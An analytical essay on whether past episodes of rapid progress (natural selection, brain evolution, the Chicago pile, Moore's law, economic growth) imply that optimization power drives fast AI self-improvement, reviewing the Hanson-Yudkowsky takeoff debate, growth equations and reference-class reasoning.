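# Do past cases of rapid progress show that optimization power makes AI advance fast?

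## The claim that optimization power yields fast progress

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which an artificial intelligence (AI) designs a better AI, which designs a better one again, and so on until machine ability is far above the human level. Nobody has yet observed one from start to finish, so people who argue about its speed have drawn on the history of human brain evolution, the farming and industrial revolutions, and the long improvement of computer chips and software. Some conclude from these cases that progress is generally fast once a strong optimizer works on a problem. Others look at the same cases and expect AI to improve about as gradually as other technologies have. The first claim is usually stated too imprecisely to check against the cases.

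The argument goes back to I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the idea to a 1959 paper by Good and finds a looser version in a 1951 remark by Turing. The widely quoted version is in Good's 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century (quoted on organism.earth's page of quotations from Good).

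The date was wrong, but the word "unquestionably" is the more interesting weakness. Even if a machine can design a better machine, the improvement may be small or take a long time. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10 percent more capable than itself, the successor designs one 5 percent more capable, and the gains keep halving. No machine in the series would ever be much more than 21 percent more capable than the first.

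Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued over this gap on a blog in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and a live debate from 2011. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) recast his side as a question about returns on investment: if an AI uses its thinking to improve its own thinking, how much more thinking does it get in return?

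### Measuring optimization power

Optimization power is Yudkowsky's term for how strongly a process pushes outcomes toward a goal. A process that doesn't think can still have optimization power. Natural selection has it because it produces DNA strings that replicate far better than random ones. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, had it only at chess.

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky proposed a way to measure optimization power. His method ranks all possible outcomes by how well they serve the goal, then calculates the share that are at least as good as the one achieved. A smaller share means that the process hit a narrower target. Because these shares are often tiny, he takes the base-2 logarithm of the reciprocal, which gives a figure in bits. If a lock has 1,024 settings and only one opens it, opening it takes 10 bits of optimization. If four settings open it, it takes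 8 bits. A one-in-a-million outcome takes about 20 bits.

The measure depends on knowing the goal and choosing a baseline for what would happen without an optimizer. Yudkowsky conceded that for most real problems nobody can calculate it. One commenter on the post raised a more awkward problem, that the measure doesn't account for how many attempts the process made. A burglar who opens a lock by trying all 1,024 settings and a locksmith who opens it by listening to the tumblers both score 10 bits. Yudkowsky left resource use out of the measure but included it in his definition of intelligence, which is *efficient* optimization across many domains.

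The speed of progress depends mostly on how much search each improvement takes. Drawing N outcomes at random and keeping the best typically gives a result in about the top 1/N, or about log₂N bits of optimization. A thousand draws therefore give about ten bits, and the eleventh bit takes another thousand. Blind search has steeply diminishing returns, and whatever evolution or engineers achieve beyond it comes from structure in the problem, where one success makes the next easier to find.

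Historical records do not measure optimization in bits. Yudkowsky granted in 2013 that the narrowness of a target does not correspond very directly to most of what historians can observe. People on both sides therefore use proxies. They count generations of selection, researchers or research spending to measure the optimization going in, and use things like brain size, transistor counts or economic output to measure the capability coming out. Each of these substitutions can introduce errors into the argument.

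### Returns, feedback and the calendar

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that the rate at which a system's intelligence improves equals the optimization power applied to it divided by its recalcitrance, his word for how hard the system is to improve. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, describes this formula as true by definition. That seems right, so the forecast depends on what Bostrom adds about the two quantities. He expected optimization power to rise as AI neared human level, first because success attracts money and people, and then because of crossover, the point past which the system's own work produces most of its improvement. He expected recalcitrance to hold steady or fall. He concluded that the step from human-level AI to superintelligence would probably take between minutes and years, though he did not rule out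 decades.

*Superintelligence 6* is sceptical about both halves. A human-level AI might improve easily by buying more hardware or reading the whole internet, but its builders would probably have used up those gains on the way to human level. And the claim that optimization power will rise doesn't specify by how much. Suppose Google made its search engine 10 percent faster. If its employees spend about 0.5 percent of their working hours searching, the company saves 0.05 percent of its work time, and its next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback loop is very far from crossover.

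The Google example also shows how easily people confuse three separate claims. The first is that, over the range that matters, more optimization keeps producing more capability, and the optimization needed for the next step does not rise steeply. The second is that growth speeds up when the capability gained is used to gain more. Writers call this loop recursive self-improvement when an AI improves AI, and the philosopher Toby Ord uses the term broadly enough to include loops that soon die out. The third is that AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it in only days to about a year. People now call that a fast takeoff, and "hard takeoff" and "foom" are older names for its extreme form.

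Good returns on optimization, a feedback loop and a sudden jump can each occur without the others. Yudkowsky reads the fossil record as showing that natural selection improved the brains of human ancestors at a steady or rising pace. That would be good returns without deliberate feedback, since no early human used a better brain to redesign its own genes. A compiler, the program that turns source code into machine code, can optimize itself and run faster, but Yudkowsky points out in *Sustained Strong Recursion* that it speeds itself up only once, so it has feedback without continuing returns. The same post describes an investor who holds $100,000 in bonds at 5 percent and reinvests 80 percent of the interest. The rate of return is constant and the interest earns more interest, but the money takes about 17 years to double. A single invention can cause a sudden jump without any feedback loop.

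Past cases are mainly evidence about the returns on optimization. Yudkowsky himself stresses that humans developed farming, science and computers without being able to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, so a complete loop of self-improvement of the kind he fears has no precedent. He asks each side to write down a curve relating cumulative investment to output and say which past observations would falsify it. For instance, if the returns claim is wrong, there should be cases in which ten times the optimization produced only one more step of the same size. People also disagree about which cases to use.

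### The growth equations

A simple equation, dy/dt = c·y^p, shows how feedback affects growth. Here y is capability, dy/dt is how fast it rises, c sets the overall pace, and p describes how strongly present capability adds to progress. When p = 0, capability adds nothing to progress, as when an outside optimizer works at a constant rate, and growth is linear. The percentage growth rate is dy/dt divided by y, or c·y^(p−1). As y rises, this rate falls if p is below 1, stays constant if p = 1, which is exponential growth, and rises if p is above 1.

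The table starts every case at y = 1 with growth of 10 percent a year (c = 0.1) and shows how many years each doubling takes.

| p | From 1 to 2 | From 2 to 4 | From 4 to 8 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.3 | 11.7 | 16.6 | each doubling takes 41% longer |
| 1 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 6.9 | exponential |
| 1.1 | 6.7 | 6.2 | 5.8 | infinite after 100 years |
| 2 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.25 | infinite after 10 years |

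For p = 2 the solution is y = 1/(1 − 0.1t), which diverges at ten years. Nothing physical becomes infinite, so the divergence only means that some factor outside the equation must eventually limit growth.

One possible limit on growth is the time each round of improvement takes. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues that growth cannot become infinite in a finite time unless the time per round rapidly approaches zero. If every round takes at least a month, at most twelve rounds fit in a year, and twelve finite improvements make a finite total. Growth can still be faster than exponential, for example if each round multiplies capability by a larger factor than the one before.

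Yudkowsky's own example of closing a loop starts with human researchers who double computer speeds every 18 months. If the researchers themselves run on those computers, the first doubling still takes 18 months, but the next takes 9, the one after that 4.5, and the whole infinite series takes 36. This assumes the researchers upgrade only at each doubling; if they move to faster machines continuously, the total is about 26 months. In terms of speed, this is the p = 2 case. He offers the number only as a hint that faster researchers should improve chips faster than the present trend, not as a forecast.

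In the comments under *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky described the general step as rewriting a curve y = F(t) as dy/dt = F(y). He added that most AIs would not take off this way, since a flat or bounded F gets stuck. A commenter replied that it is an open question which AIs would gain the extra power in the equation, and that still seems to be the main question. *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008) argued that a process turned on itself should either level off or explode, with almost no chance of progress at a human pace in between. The equation supports this dichotomy less than it may appear to. If dy/dt is proportional to y^p with p = 1.1, growth eventually explodes, but capability first takes about fifty years to grow a thousandfold, compared with about seventy for an exponential with the same initial growth rate. For the first few doublings, an observer could hardly tell the two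 apart.

For research, growth economists use a more detailed law, dA/dt = A^(1−β)·R^λ. A is the level of the technology, such as how efficiently a program uses a computer, and R is the research input, such as the effective number of researchers. The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. Doubling R doubles the speed of progress if λ = 1, but multiplies it by only 1.41 if λ = 0.5. The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find as the technology improves. Dividing both sides by A gives the technology's growth rate, R^λ/A^β, so each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β unless extra research makes up for it.

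The two exponents determine r, the returns parameter, which is the number of times A doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. If research grows at a steady rate, cumulative research in the long run doubles as often as R does, and the technology also settles into steady growth. This requires R^λ/A^β to stay constant. Each doubling of R multiplies R^λ by 2^λ, so A^β must grow by the same factor, which means A must double λ/β times. So r = λ/β, which is 1.5 with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4.

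Suppose AI programs do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and A measures how efficiently the programs run. Doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers that the chips can hold. In suitable units R = A, and the law becomes dA/dt = A^(1+λ−β). This is the earlier equation with p = 1 + λ − β, which exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, that is, when r exceeds 1. Each doubling of A makes research 2^λ times as productive, because there are twice as many researchers, but also 2^β times as hard. The two effects cancel when r = 1. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, each doubling takes 13 percent less time than the one before. If β is 0.8 instead, r falls to 0.75 and each doubling takes 15 percent longer than the one before.

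Diminishing returns alone therefore do not prevent acceleration. In the accelerating case just given, β is positive, so a fixed team of researchers would find its work getting harder over time. A critic who shows that ideas are getting harder to find has shown that β is above zero, but the critic's argument requires β to be above λ. Likewise, r above 1 is enough for acceleration only if nothing else holds the research back. If experiments also need chips or laboratory time that software progress does not supply, doubling A might multiply the effective research input by only 1.41. R then grows as the square root of A, and the threshold for acceleration moves from r = 1 to r = 2.

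The law also shows why arguments about whether recalcitrance is rising or falling can continue without being resolved. With β = 0.4, the research needed to add one fixed unit to A falls as A grows, while the research needed to double A rises, so both descriptions fit the same history. The threshold at r = 1 avoids this ambiguity for a given technology, which is a good reason to use the measured values of r for chips and software.

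### The Chicago pile

Yudkowsky uses the first human-made critical nuclear reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on 2 December 1942, to illustrate how a small change in returns can make a large difference. He says he chose it as a simple process to begin with and does not intend an argument by analogy, since uranium atoms are not intelligent.

The behavior of a pile of uranium and graphite bricks depends on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces by splitting atoms. If k is below 1, the chain reaction dies out. At k = 0.99, a neutron entering the pile leads to about 100 neutrons in total. While k was still below 1, the neutron level rose and then levelled off each time Fermi's team drew out a neutron-absorbing rod by another six inches. At 3:25 p.m. Fermi ordered another twelve inches and predicted that this time the level would not level off. It doubled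 about every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down 28 minutes later, after about fourteen doublings, or a roughly 16,000-fold increase.

At that point k was 1.0006. The doubling time was as long as two minutes because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons came late, from the further breakdown of fission products. Counting only the prompt neutrons, k was 0.9946, so the pile could not sustain itself without the late ones. Yudkowsky writes that if k had been 1.0006 for prompt neutrons alone, the pile would have doubled every tenth of a second. Growth would have been about 1,200 times as fast with the same multiplication per round, only because each round would have taken less time.

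The threshold at k = 1 in the pile differs from the one at r = 1 in a research loop. Below k = 1 the reaction dies out, and above it the reaction grows as an ordinary exponential. A research loop with r a little below 1 keeps improving, but at a falling percentage rate.

### Fizzle, combustion, explosion

Yudkowsky uses k as a metaphor to lay out three positions on AI. In the "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1. The argument is that most search problems grow exponentially, so an AI that invests work w in itself gets back only about log(w). With w = 1,024 and base-2 logarithms, the first return is 10, reinvesting it raises the return to 10.014, and further rounds add almost nothing. On this view, a million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would accomplish only slightly more than one. In 2013 Yudkowsky knew of nobody who had defended this view seriously and at length, though he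 suspected a selection effect, since people who expect nothing interesting to happen seldom write papers about it.

Yudkowsky places Hanson's view closest to "intelligence combustion", with k slightly above 1, though he notes that Hanson had not confirmed this. The world economy is already full of clever agents who reinvest what they gain, and it has grown roughly exponentially for decades. On this view, any single AI would be a small addition to an economy of more than seven billion people. As machines take over more of the mental work, the whole economy grows faster, and no single project gets far ahead of the others. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who joined the argument later, also expects AI to speed up the wider economy before any machine could outpace it.

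Yudkowsky's own position is the "intelligence explosion", in which k is well above 1 and each trip round the loop takes little time. An AI can rewrite its software or rent more computers without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory, much as prompt neutrons act before the delayed ones. He was far less definite about timing than his reputation suggests, writing that the time between the start of sustained self-improvement and superintelligence "might be months or years, or days or seconds".

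Hanson also expected fast growth. He predicted that the world economy would come to double every month to every year, and doubling monthly would make it about four thousand times larger in twelve months. He and Yudkowsky disagreed more about whether growth would keep accelerating inside a single project or improvements would spread quickly enough for everyone to advance together. Yudkowsky partly conceded that point. Chess programs had improved faster once their makers began to share code, and this, along with Hanson's argument that AI designs would grow more alike, moved him toward thinking that a world of many AIs trading improvements was "not completely unthinkable".

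## How a past case can count as evidence about AI

Hanson and Yudkowsky mostly agreed about the facts of the past. When Yudkowsky described the origin of life in one of his 2008 posts, Hanson's only correction was that life probably began before Earth existed. They disagreed about how to use such history to forecast AI. Hanson trusted measured regularities and concepts that had already worked on familiar problems. Yudkowsky thought that a regularity holds only as long as its causes stay the same, and that AI would change them.

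### Test near, apply far

A forecaster taking the outside view predicts from how similar past cases went, without considering the causes at work in the current one. The inside view starts from the details of the case itself. For everyday planning, psychologists have good evidence that the outside view does better. Yudkowsky's post *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010) describes an experiment on Christmas shopping. People who had planned where, when and how they would shop expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who had simply estimated a finishing date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days early but finished them one day early. When asked about earlier essays, they said that one day was usual.

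Hanson applied this lesson to AI in *Outside View of Singularity*, a 2008 post that Yudkowsky quotes at length. Hanson saw steady very long-run growth, broken by rare jumps to a faster rate when animal brains, humans, farming and industry appeared. He projected the next jump from the statistics of the earlier ones. He expected people to object that AI is an exception, and reminded them of the dot-com boom, when the old rules supposedly no longer applied.

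Hanson thought that only some resemblances to AI make a past case useful as evidence. In *Abstraction, Not Analogy*, he uses a hammer as an example. Someone working out how hard it hits needs its length, the mass of its head and how much energy it loses in recoil, and can ignore its colour, but colour and texture matter to someone deciding whether it would look good on a wall. So no feature is deep or superficial in itself, and an abstraction (a description that keeps some details and drops the rest) is good or bad only for a purpose. For AI, Hanson chose the abstractions of economists who study growth and innovation. He told Yudkowsky that thousands of researchers had spent decades trying them out on other systems whose capacity depends mainly on knowledge.

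In *Test Near, Apply Far*, Hanson gives a general rule: because it is easy to invent a concept that fits a remote event, a new concept should first prove useful where data are plentiful. Companies used to ask him whether prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, could forecast the distant future. He said yes, but told them to test any doubts on questions that come in large numbers and resolve soon. He later applied the rule himself in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, where he argues that AI is unlikely to arrive without much warning, partly because citation counts show no academic field advancing in large jumps. Citations are plentiful, but they measure the attention a paper receives, which is quite different from what a machine can do.

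Yudkowsky asked how Hanson would have forecast the arrival of human intelligence under his rule of using only concepts that someone could have tested beforehand. Hanson conceded that some hypothetical observers might not have had enough evidence to make a decent forecast. This is a real drawback of the rule, which would have kept such an observer from accepting the true theory of what was coming along with many false ones.

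### When the causes change

In *The Weak Inside View*, Yudkowsky argues that the right way to make a prediction depends on the problem. Engineers can calculate how something new will behave if every part obeys known laws, as they did for the first moon rocket. Past results predict better than detailed plans when a case is one more of many with the same causes. He thinks both methods fail when the causes themselves change, and that the best anyone can do then is reason about the causes and draw loose conclusions where the arguments strongly favor one side. He was willing to say that progress should speed up at some point, but not that its doubling time should halve.

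His 2013 paper supports this with the Lucas critique, an argument the economist Robert Lucas published in 1976. Economists had observed that when inflation was high, unemployment tended to be low, and vice versa. This trade-off is called the Phillips curve. Suppose workers expect prices to rise by 2 percent and settle for a 2 percent raise. If prices then rise by 6 percent, labour becomes cheaper in real terms and employers hire more people. A central bank that studied years of such data might decide to accept permanent 6 percent inflation in return for lower unemployment. But once workers expect 6 percent inflation, they ask for 6 percent raises, so the extra hiring ends while the inflation stays. In the 1970s the United States had both high inflation and high unemployment. Lucas concluded that forecasts of a new policy's effects should rest on things the policy doesn't change, such as people's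 preferences and the available technology.

Yudkowsky's example of a curve that would break in this way is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had extended a version of it past the point where a $1,000 computer has a billion times the power of a human brain. When Yudkowsky asked him whether that made sense, Kurzweil replied that superintelligent machines would keep the curve going. Yudkowsky thought this had cause and effect backwards, because engineers produce the curve and much faster engineers should make it rise more steeply.

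The Lucas critique supports only part of that conclusion. It gives a reason to expect that an old curve may break, but not that it will break upward, and the Phillips curve broke for the worse. Expecting an upward break requires a separate argument, that faster thinkers finish sooner, which holds only for work limited by the speed of thinking. Yudkowsky acknowledged that fast tools and sensors would also be necessary. Hanson was also unsure that his own trend would hold, and put the chance that his series of growth jumps would fail to continue at between a quarter and a half.

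### Reference class tennis

To use the outside view, a forecaster must choose a reference class, the set of past cases to which the new one belongs. Hanson used the great economic transitions and forecast a jump in the growth rate of the whole economy. Kurzweil used Moore's law and forecast that the same curve would continue. A contributor to the discussion site LessWrong used beliefs in the coming of a new world, claimed that such beliefs had come true 0 percent of the time, and forecast that nothing much would happen. Yudkowsky called this kind of dispute "reference class tennis". He added that if he had to choose a class, he would pick the origin of life and the step from natural selection to human design, which would make expecting business as usual look far too cautious.

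He also explained that the outside view works for Christmas shopping because this Christmas resembles past ones about as closely as they resemble each other. Self-improving AI, however, differs from farming and industry more than those two differ from each other. The shopping and essay experiments therefore lend little support to a projection from four growth jumps, and saying that the details are unnecessary is a poor reply to someone who asks what caused those jumps. Yudkowsky also objected that Hanson's forecast of the economy's next doubling time was more precise than anyone's knowledge allows, though he admitted that "I don't know, so you can't know either" is a suspicious argument.

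Hanson replied in the comments that he had done much more than project one trend. He saw inside and outside views as the ends of a continuum based on how closely a concept sticks to features that everyone can observe. He thought people should compare concepts by how well grounded they are and how well they have worked in the past.

But someone still has to decide which cases belong together. In *Whence Your Abstractions?*, Yudkowsky (2008) objected that grouping brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI under the single word "singularity" already makes most of Hanson's argument. He also returned to Hanson's claim that a hammer's volume and mass determine how hard it is to carry in a tool kit. A thin ten-foot pin has little volume or mass, but anyone who pictures packing it can see that it would be awkward. Yudkowsky seems to be right on this point. Hanson's choice of class also rests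 on a belief about causes, that growth in knowledge works in a similar way in farms, factories and machine minds. This doesn't show that Yudkowsky's own beliefs about causes are any better, and people can disagree about causes as easily as about classes.

### The conflicting curves

Yudkowsky's 2013 paper lists historical facts that might bear on the returns to thinking. Here are seven of them.

| Process | What went in and what came out | Returns |
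|---|---|---|
| A fixed chess program on faster hardware | Exponentially more computing power gives a linear rise in playing strength | Logarithmic |
| Brains, from chimpanzee to human | About four times the cortex goes with more than four times the real-world ability | Better than proportional |
| Human evolution | *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*: the second step did not take ten times as long as the first | No steep rise in the time needed |
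| Computer chips | Exponentially growing investment gives speeds that grow at a faster exponential rate | Better than proportional |
| The world economy | Exponentially growing investment gives exponentially growing output | Roughly proportional |
| Science | Exponentially growing numbers of papers give, in a cynic's view, the same progress each year | Almost nothing for the extra papers |
| Books in Europe | After the printing press, the number of books written rises faster than exponentially | Input not stated |

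Some of these facts are less certain than others. Yudkowsky says he is the cynic in the science row, and he warns against crediting brain size alone for the human advantage, because the brain's "software" changed too. Even so, the list refutes two generalisations. One is that returns to thinking are always logarithmic, as someone who expects an AI to fizzle out might hope. The other is that more optimization always brings fast progress, but the chess and science rows show large increases in effort with modest results.

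Yudkowsky inferred that no single law covers all the cases. He also rejected counting how many cases show each shape of curve and treating AI as another random draw from the same set. Because all the facts are true together, he argued, they must describe different parts of one function with many inputs, including the amount of computing power, the quality of the program, and the number and speed of the researchers. He wanted a causal model that would reproduce every case.

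That logic is sound, but it leaves the modeller a lot of freedom. A model with a separate adjustable input for each fact can fit the whole table and rule out nothing. The first two rows both involve more computation for a thinker, yet the returns are poor in chess and good in brains. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky explains that Deep Blue searched the raw tree of possible moves while Garry Kasparov, a human, searched the game's "compressed regularities", so extra hardware is worth more to a more sophisticated mind. This may well be true, but it adds a second input to reconcile two facts he already knew. It would be more convincing if it also predicted something new, for example that better chess programs gain more rating points from each doubling of hardware than worse ones do.

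Yudkowsky had made the same kind of complaint about economists. In one theory of growth, new ideas come from combining old ones three at a time, so 100 ideas offer 161,700 combinations. The rest of the theory uses only the conclusion that there are more possible ideas than people to explore them. Any other theory with that conclusion would fit the data equally well, so the data are not evidence that ideas combine in threes.

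*Permitted Possibilities and Locality* describes outcomes that his analysis rules out. In one, programmers push an AI that does little to modify itself up to human level, then to the level of a very smart human and somewhat beyond, and it keeps improving smoothly without an intelligence explosion. But these outcomes concern the future. It is much harder to find a way the past could have gone that would have counted against him, which is a serious gap for anyone who offers history as support. His later call for falsifiable curves was a sensible attempt to close that gap.

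Hanson answered that flexible models are easy to build. In *Beware Hockey-Stick Plans* he imagines a company that studies many models of demand for its product and finds that nearly all give either slow growth or an explosion. It tells investors that even a 0.1 percent chance of the explosion justifies investing a million dollars. The flaw in this argument is that very few million-dollar investments have returned billions, no matter how many models allow for it. He also thought the fourfold difference in brain size was far from enough to show that natural selection had escaped diminishing returns.

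Yudkowsky then asked for a criterion, applicable to both of them, for how many new assumptions could be added to a tested model before it became untested. He pointed out that Hanson's own model of an economy with machine workers did not discuss minds faster than human ones. Hanson replied that he had used one of the simplest standard models, in which a single number for labour covers how many workers there are, how long they work and how fast they think. This reply defends one model but does not give a general criterion. Economists tested their growth theories on economies in which every researcher had a human brain, so applying those theories to machine researchers is also a step from near to far.

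### Four questions for each case

Asking the same four questions about every case can at least partly satisfy both Hanson, who insists on measurement, and Yudkowsky, who insists on causes.

1. **What was the input, and did anyone measure it?** A graph of transistor counts against the calendar shows no input, since years do not design chips. Yudkowsky points out that the same graph fits a story about rising investment and another about researchers who think at a certain speed. The stories give different forecasts once the researchers change.

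2. **Does the output resemble the capability that people want to forecast?** The number of scientific papers doubles about every 27 years, but Yudkowsky doubts that the world changed more from 1970 to 2010 than from 1930 to 1970. Someone who counts papers sees exponential growth, and someone who looks for changes in daily life may see none.

3. **Did the output return as input?** With farming and science only part of it did, since brains stayed the same. Hanson notes that such partial loops are common in ordinary growth. Cheaper transport widens markets, wider markets allow firms to specialise, and specialised firms improve transport. So it matters how much of the gain came back, and to which part of the process.

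4. **What set the pace, and did someone choose the case because it was dramatic?** Yudkowsky suggests that Intel may have adjusted its research spending to meet the industry's expectations of Moore's law. If so, the smooth curve partly reflects a business plan, and the difficulty of making better chips may have been far more uneven.

Past cases can lose their value as evidence because of how they were chosen. Suppose that either 30 percent of technologies go through a sudden burst of progress or only 10 percent do, and that someone starts with odds of 1 to 3 in favor of the higher figure. If she picks a technology at random and finds a burst, the odds become even, because that result is three times as likely if the higher figure is right. But if an advocate searches fifty technologies for a burst and reports only that he found one, her odds should stay at almost exactly 1 to 3, because he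 had a better than 99 percent chance of finding one either way. Hanson's growth transitions and Yudkowsky's origin of life both entered the debate because they were dramatic, so the mere fact that they happened is only weak evidence of how often such jumps occur.

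## From natural selection to brains to engineering

Yudkowsky brought up the origin of life because he sees it as the first of several times a new kind of optimizer appeared and the speed of progress changed. He set out this history in four blog posts in November 2008, which run from chance chemistry through natural selection and animal brains to human engineers. The next step he has in mind is an AI that redesigns itself.

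### From chance to selection

In *The First World Takeover* (2008), Yudkowsky describes roughly the first nine billion years of the universe as a time without optimizers. Some stars burned longer than others, but they did not pass their qualities on to new stars. How common something was depended on how likely it was to form by accident and how long it lasted. An object that required 40 bits of optimization would turn up about once in a trillion tries, and one that required 1,000 bits would not turn up anywhere.

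The first replicator, perhaps a short strand of RNA, copied itself with occasional errors. Yudkowsky supposes it had one chance in 10³⁰ of forming. Ten billion copies would make the pattern ten billion times as common, but he thinks the errors mattered far more. Some faulty copies replicated better than the original, became common, and produced faulty copies of their own, so each success became the starting point for the next search. If ten rounds of copying each produce 1,000 variants, the best variant founds the next round, and good designs always have better ones nearby, the process gives about 100 bits of optimization after 10,000 tries, whereas blind search would need about 10³⁰ tries.

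One commenter on the post objected, correctly, that lifeless processes optimize too, since rainwater finds short routes to the sea and cracks find the weakest path through a material. A river even deepens the channel it has found, but it does not produce other rivers with slightly different channels, some of them better. Cumulative search of that kind began with the replicator, and the claim is easier to defend if it is limited to cumulative search.

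Yudkowsky's *Life's Story Continues* (2008) covers roughly the next three billion years. Selection remained the optimizer during this period but began to work differently. Cells enclosed genes together with the chemicals those genes made, so the genes survived or died as a group. DNA separated the storage of information from the chemical work and allowed more accurate copying. Sex could combine useful mutations from two parents in one descendant.

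He divides the speed of any optimizer into three factors: how many good improvements lie close to the present design, how many resources the search has, and how much searching those resources allow. In natural selection, population size is a resource, and he guesses that speed rises only with the logarithm of population size. If the benefits of helpful mutations follow an exponential distribution, the best of 1,000 is expected to be about 7.5 times as good as the average one, and the best of a million about 14.4 times. So the best mutation in a population a thousand times larger would be less than twice as good.

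### How long selection takes

In *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (2007), Yudkowsky calculates how slowly a useful mutation spreads. Suppose its carriers have on average 1.03 times as many children as everyone else, in a population of N = 100,000. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers starts at about 1 to 100,000 and grows by a factor of 1.03 each generation. The mutation has reached practically everyone when the ratio is 100,000 to 1, so the ratio has to grow by a factor of N², which takes ln(N²)/ln(1.03) generations. For a small advantage s, ln(1 + s) is close to s, so this is about 2·ln(N)/s, or 23.03/0.03 ≈ 768 generations. In a population of 500,000, it takes 875.

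At 25 years per generation, 768 generations last about 19,000 years. Most such mutations never spread to everyone, because their first few carriers may die young or happen to have no children. A new mutation with a small advantage s in a large population has a chance of about 2s of spreading to everyone. This is the usual approximation, which a commenter on LessWrong's rerun of *Evolutions Are Stupid* discusses. Here the chance is about 6 percent, so the same mutation has to arise about 17 times, on average, before it takes hold.

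Yudkowsky contrasts this with a programmer, who can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in one afternoon. If each of 100 parts takes 768 generations to spread and is useless until the previous one has spread, selection needs at least 76,800 generations, or 1.9 million years for a species that breeds every 25 years. But mutations that are useful on their own can spread at the same time, so the 768-generation delay doesn't limit how many can spread at once. The programmer's afternoon also leaves out the decades other people spent developing the computer and the programming language.

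### Brains that build on each other's work

A brain can spot a fly, aim and catch it in about a second. Yet by Hanson's dates, animals had brains for almost 600 million years before humans appeared, and in that time brains did little to change how fast new designs arose. This counts against the expectation that a new optimizer will speed up progress at once.

Yudkowsky's explanation is that animal brains were not general and their results did not accumulate. A beaver can't work out how to build a hive, or a bee how to build a dam, and what a cat learns is lost when it dies. Humans had both generality and accumulation, with results accumulating through language and later writing. This seems right, but it means the first brains were not enough on their own, and an observer at the time would have had trouble saying which missing feature mattered. Computer programs can already save and copy what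 they learn, so an AI would at least not have to wait for an equivalent of writing.

*Surprised by Brains* is a dialogue between two imaginary observers who have never seen intelligence and are arguing about early humans. The sceptic supposes that brains might be 50 percent faster than natural selection. The believer expects them to be a thousand times faster and to design complex machines within centuries. He argues that brains can use abstraction to skip most of the search, because testing a few designs reveals something about untested ones. The sceptic replies that brains have existed for ages without doing anything like this, and that they cannot build anything without ribosomes, the machinery that cells use to make proteins. The believer answers only that brains will think of a way. He later predicts that in a billion years, brains may need as little as a decade to design a machine with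 a thousand parts.

In Yudkowsky's dialogue, the sceptic's arguments are reasonable but turn out to be wrong, and even the believer is much too cautious. The dialogue is a good warning against treating the present rate of progress as a limit. But Yudkowsky wrote it knowing the outcome. Another believer could have made equally excited predictions about wings or eyes, and the sceptic would have been right to doubt that either would replace selection as the main source of new designs.

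### The object level and the meta level

Yudkowsky's June 2008 post *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* separates what an optimizer improves (the object level) from the process that does the improving (the meta level). In natural selection, a cat is at the object level, while mutation, recombination and reproduction, which are far simpler than a cat, are at the meta level. A better cat does not usually change how selection works. The major exceptions are cells, DNA and sex, which arose through selection and then changed it.

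Human history follows the same pattern. Each discovery makes others easier, so progress at the object level can accelerate while the optimizer, the human brain, stays the same. Writing and science reached the meta level by changing how people think, but only slightly. Yudkowsky compares the brain to an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, which keeps running in the background without anyone editing it.

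An AI that understood its own design could edit and improve every part of itself. Yudkowsky therefore expects a much bigger change than writing or science produced, although he thinks an AI that was too weak would achieve nothing, like a chimpanzee told to rewrite its own brain. He also imagines a series of drugs that each add five IQ points. These would change the meta level only a little, and he could believe that the economy would then double about every seven years. He objected to any forecast that gave the same doubling time for the drugs and for a self-improving AI. Hanson answered that his estimate was an average over the possible next big innovations, and that he did not expect them all to have the same effect.

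Evolution has produced few meta-level changes, meaning changes to how evolution itself works, and Yudkowsky thinks their rarity is weak evidence about how useful they are. A mutation that would speed up evolution a thousand generations later still has to help its carriers within a generation or two, or it disappears. Engineers can plan further ahead. His explanation is plausible, but there are still very few past cases in which anyone could observe what such changes do.

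### Hanson's test against the record

Hanson replied in June 2008 with *Eliezer's Meta-level Determinism*. He took Yudkowsky to be saying that growth rates rise most when a new dominant optimizer appears, less when that optimizer improves, and least after object-level inventions. If so, the history of life should show the largest accelerations when selection and human culture began, and smaller ones after cells, sex, writing and science.

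He checked this against five dramatic events in the fossil record.

| Event | Billions of years ago |
|---|---|
| First cells | 3.8 |
| Thread-like bacteria | 3.5 |
| Single cells with a nucleus | 1.8 |
| Sexual reproduction in such cells | 1.1 |
| Animals with many cells | 0.6 |

Hanson counted perhaps two of these as improvements to selection and none as the start of a new optimizer. Human culture, which should rank near the top, is much harder to see in the fossils. The gaps between the events, about 300, 1,700, 700 and 500 million years, do not shorten steadily either. Hanson granted that such a poor record can't settle the matter, and claimed only that it does not strongly support the theory. He also complained that the theory was untested.

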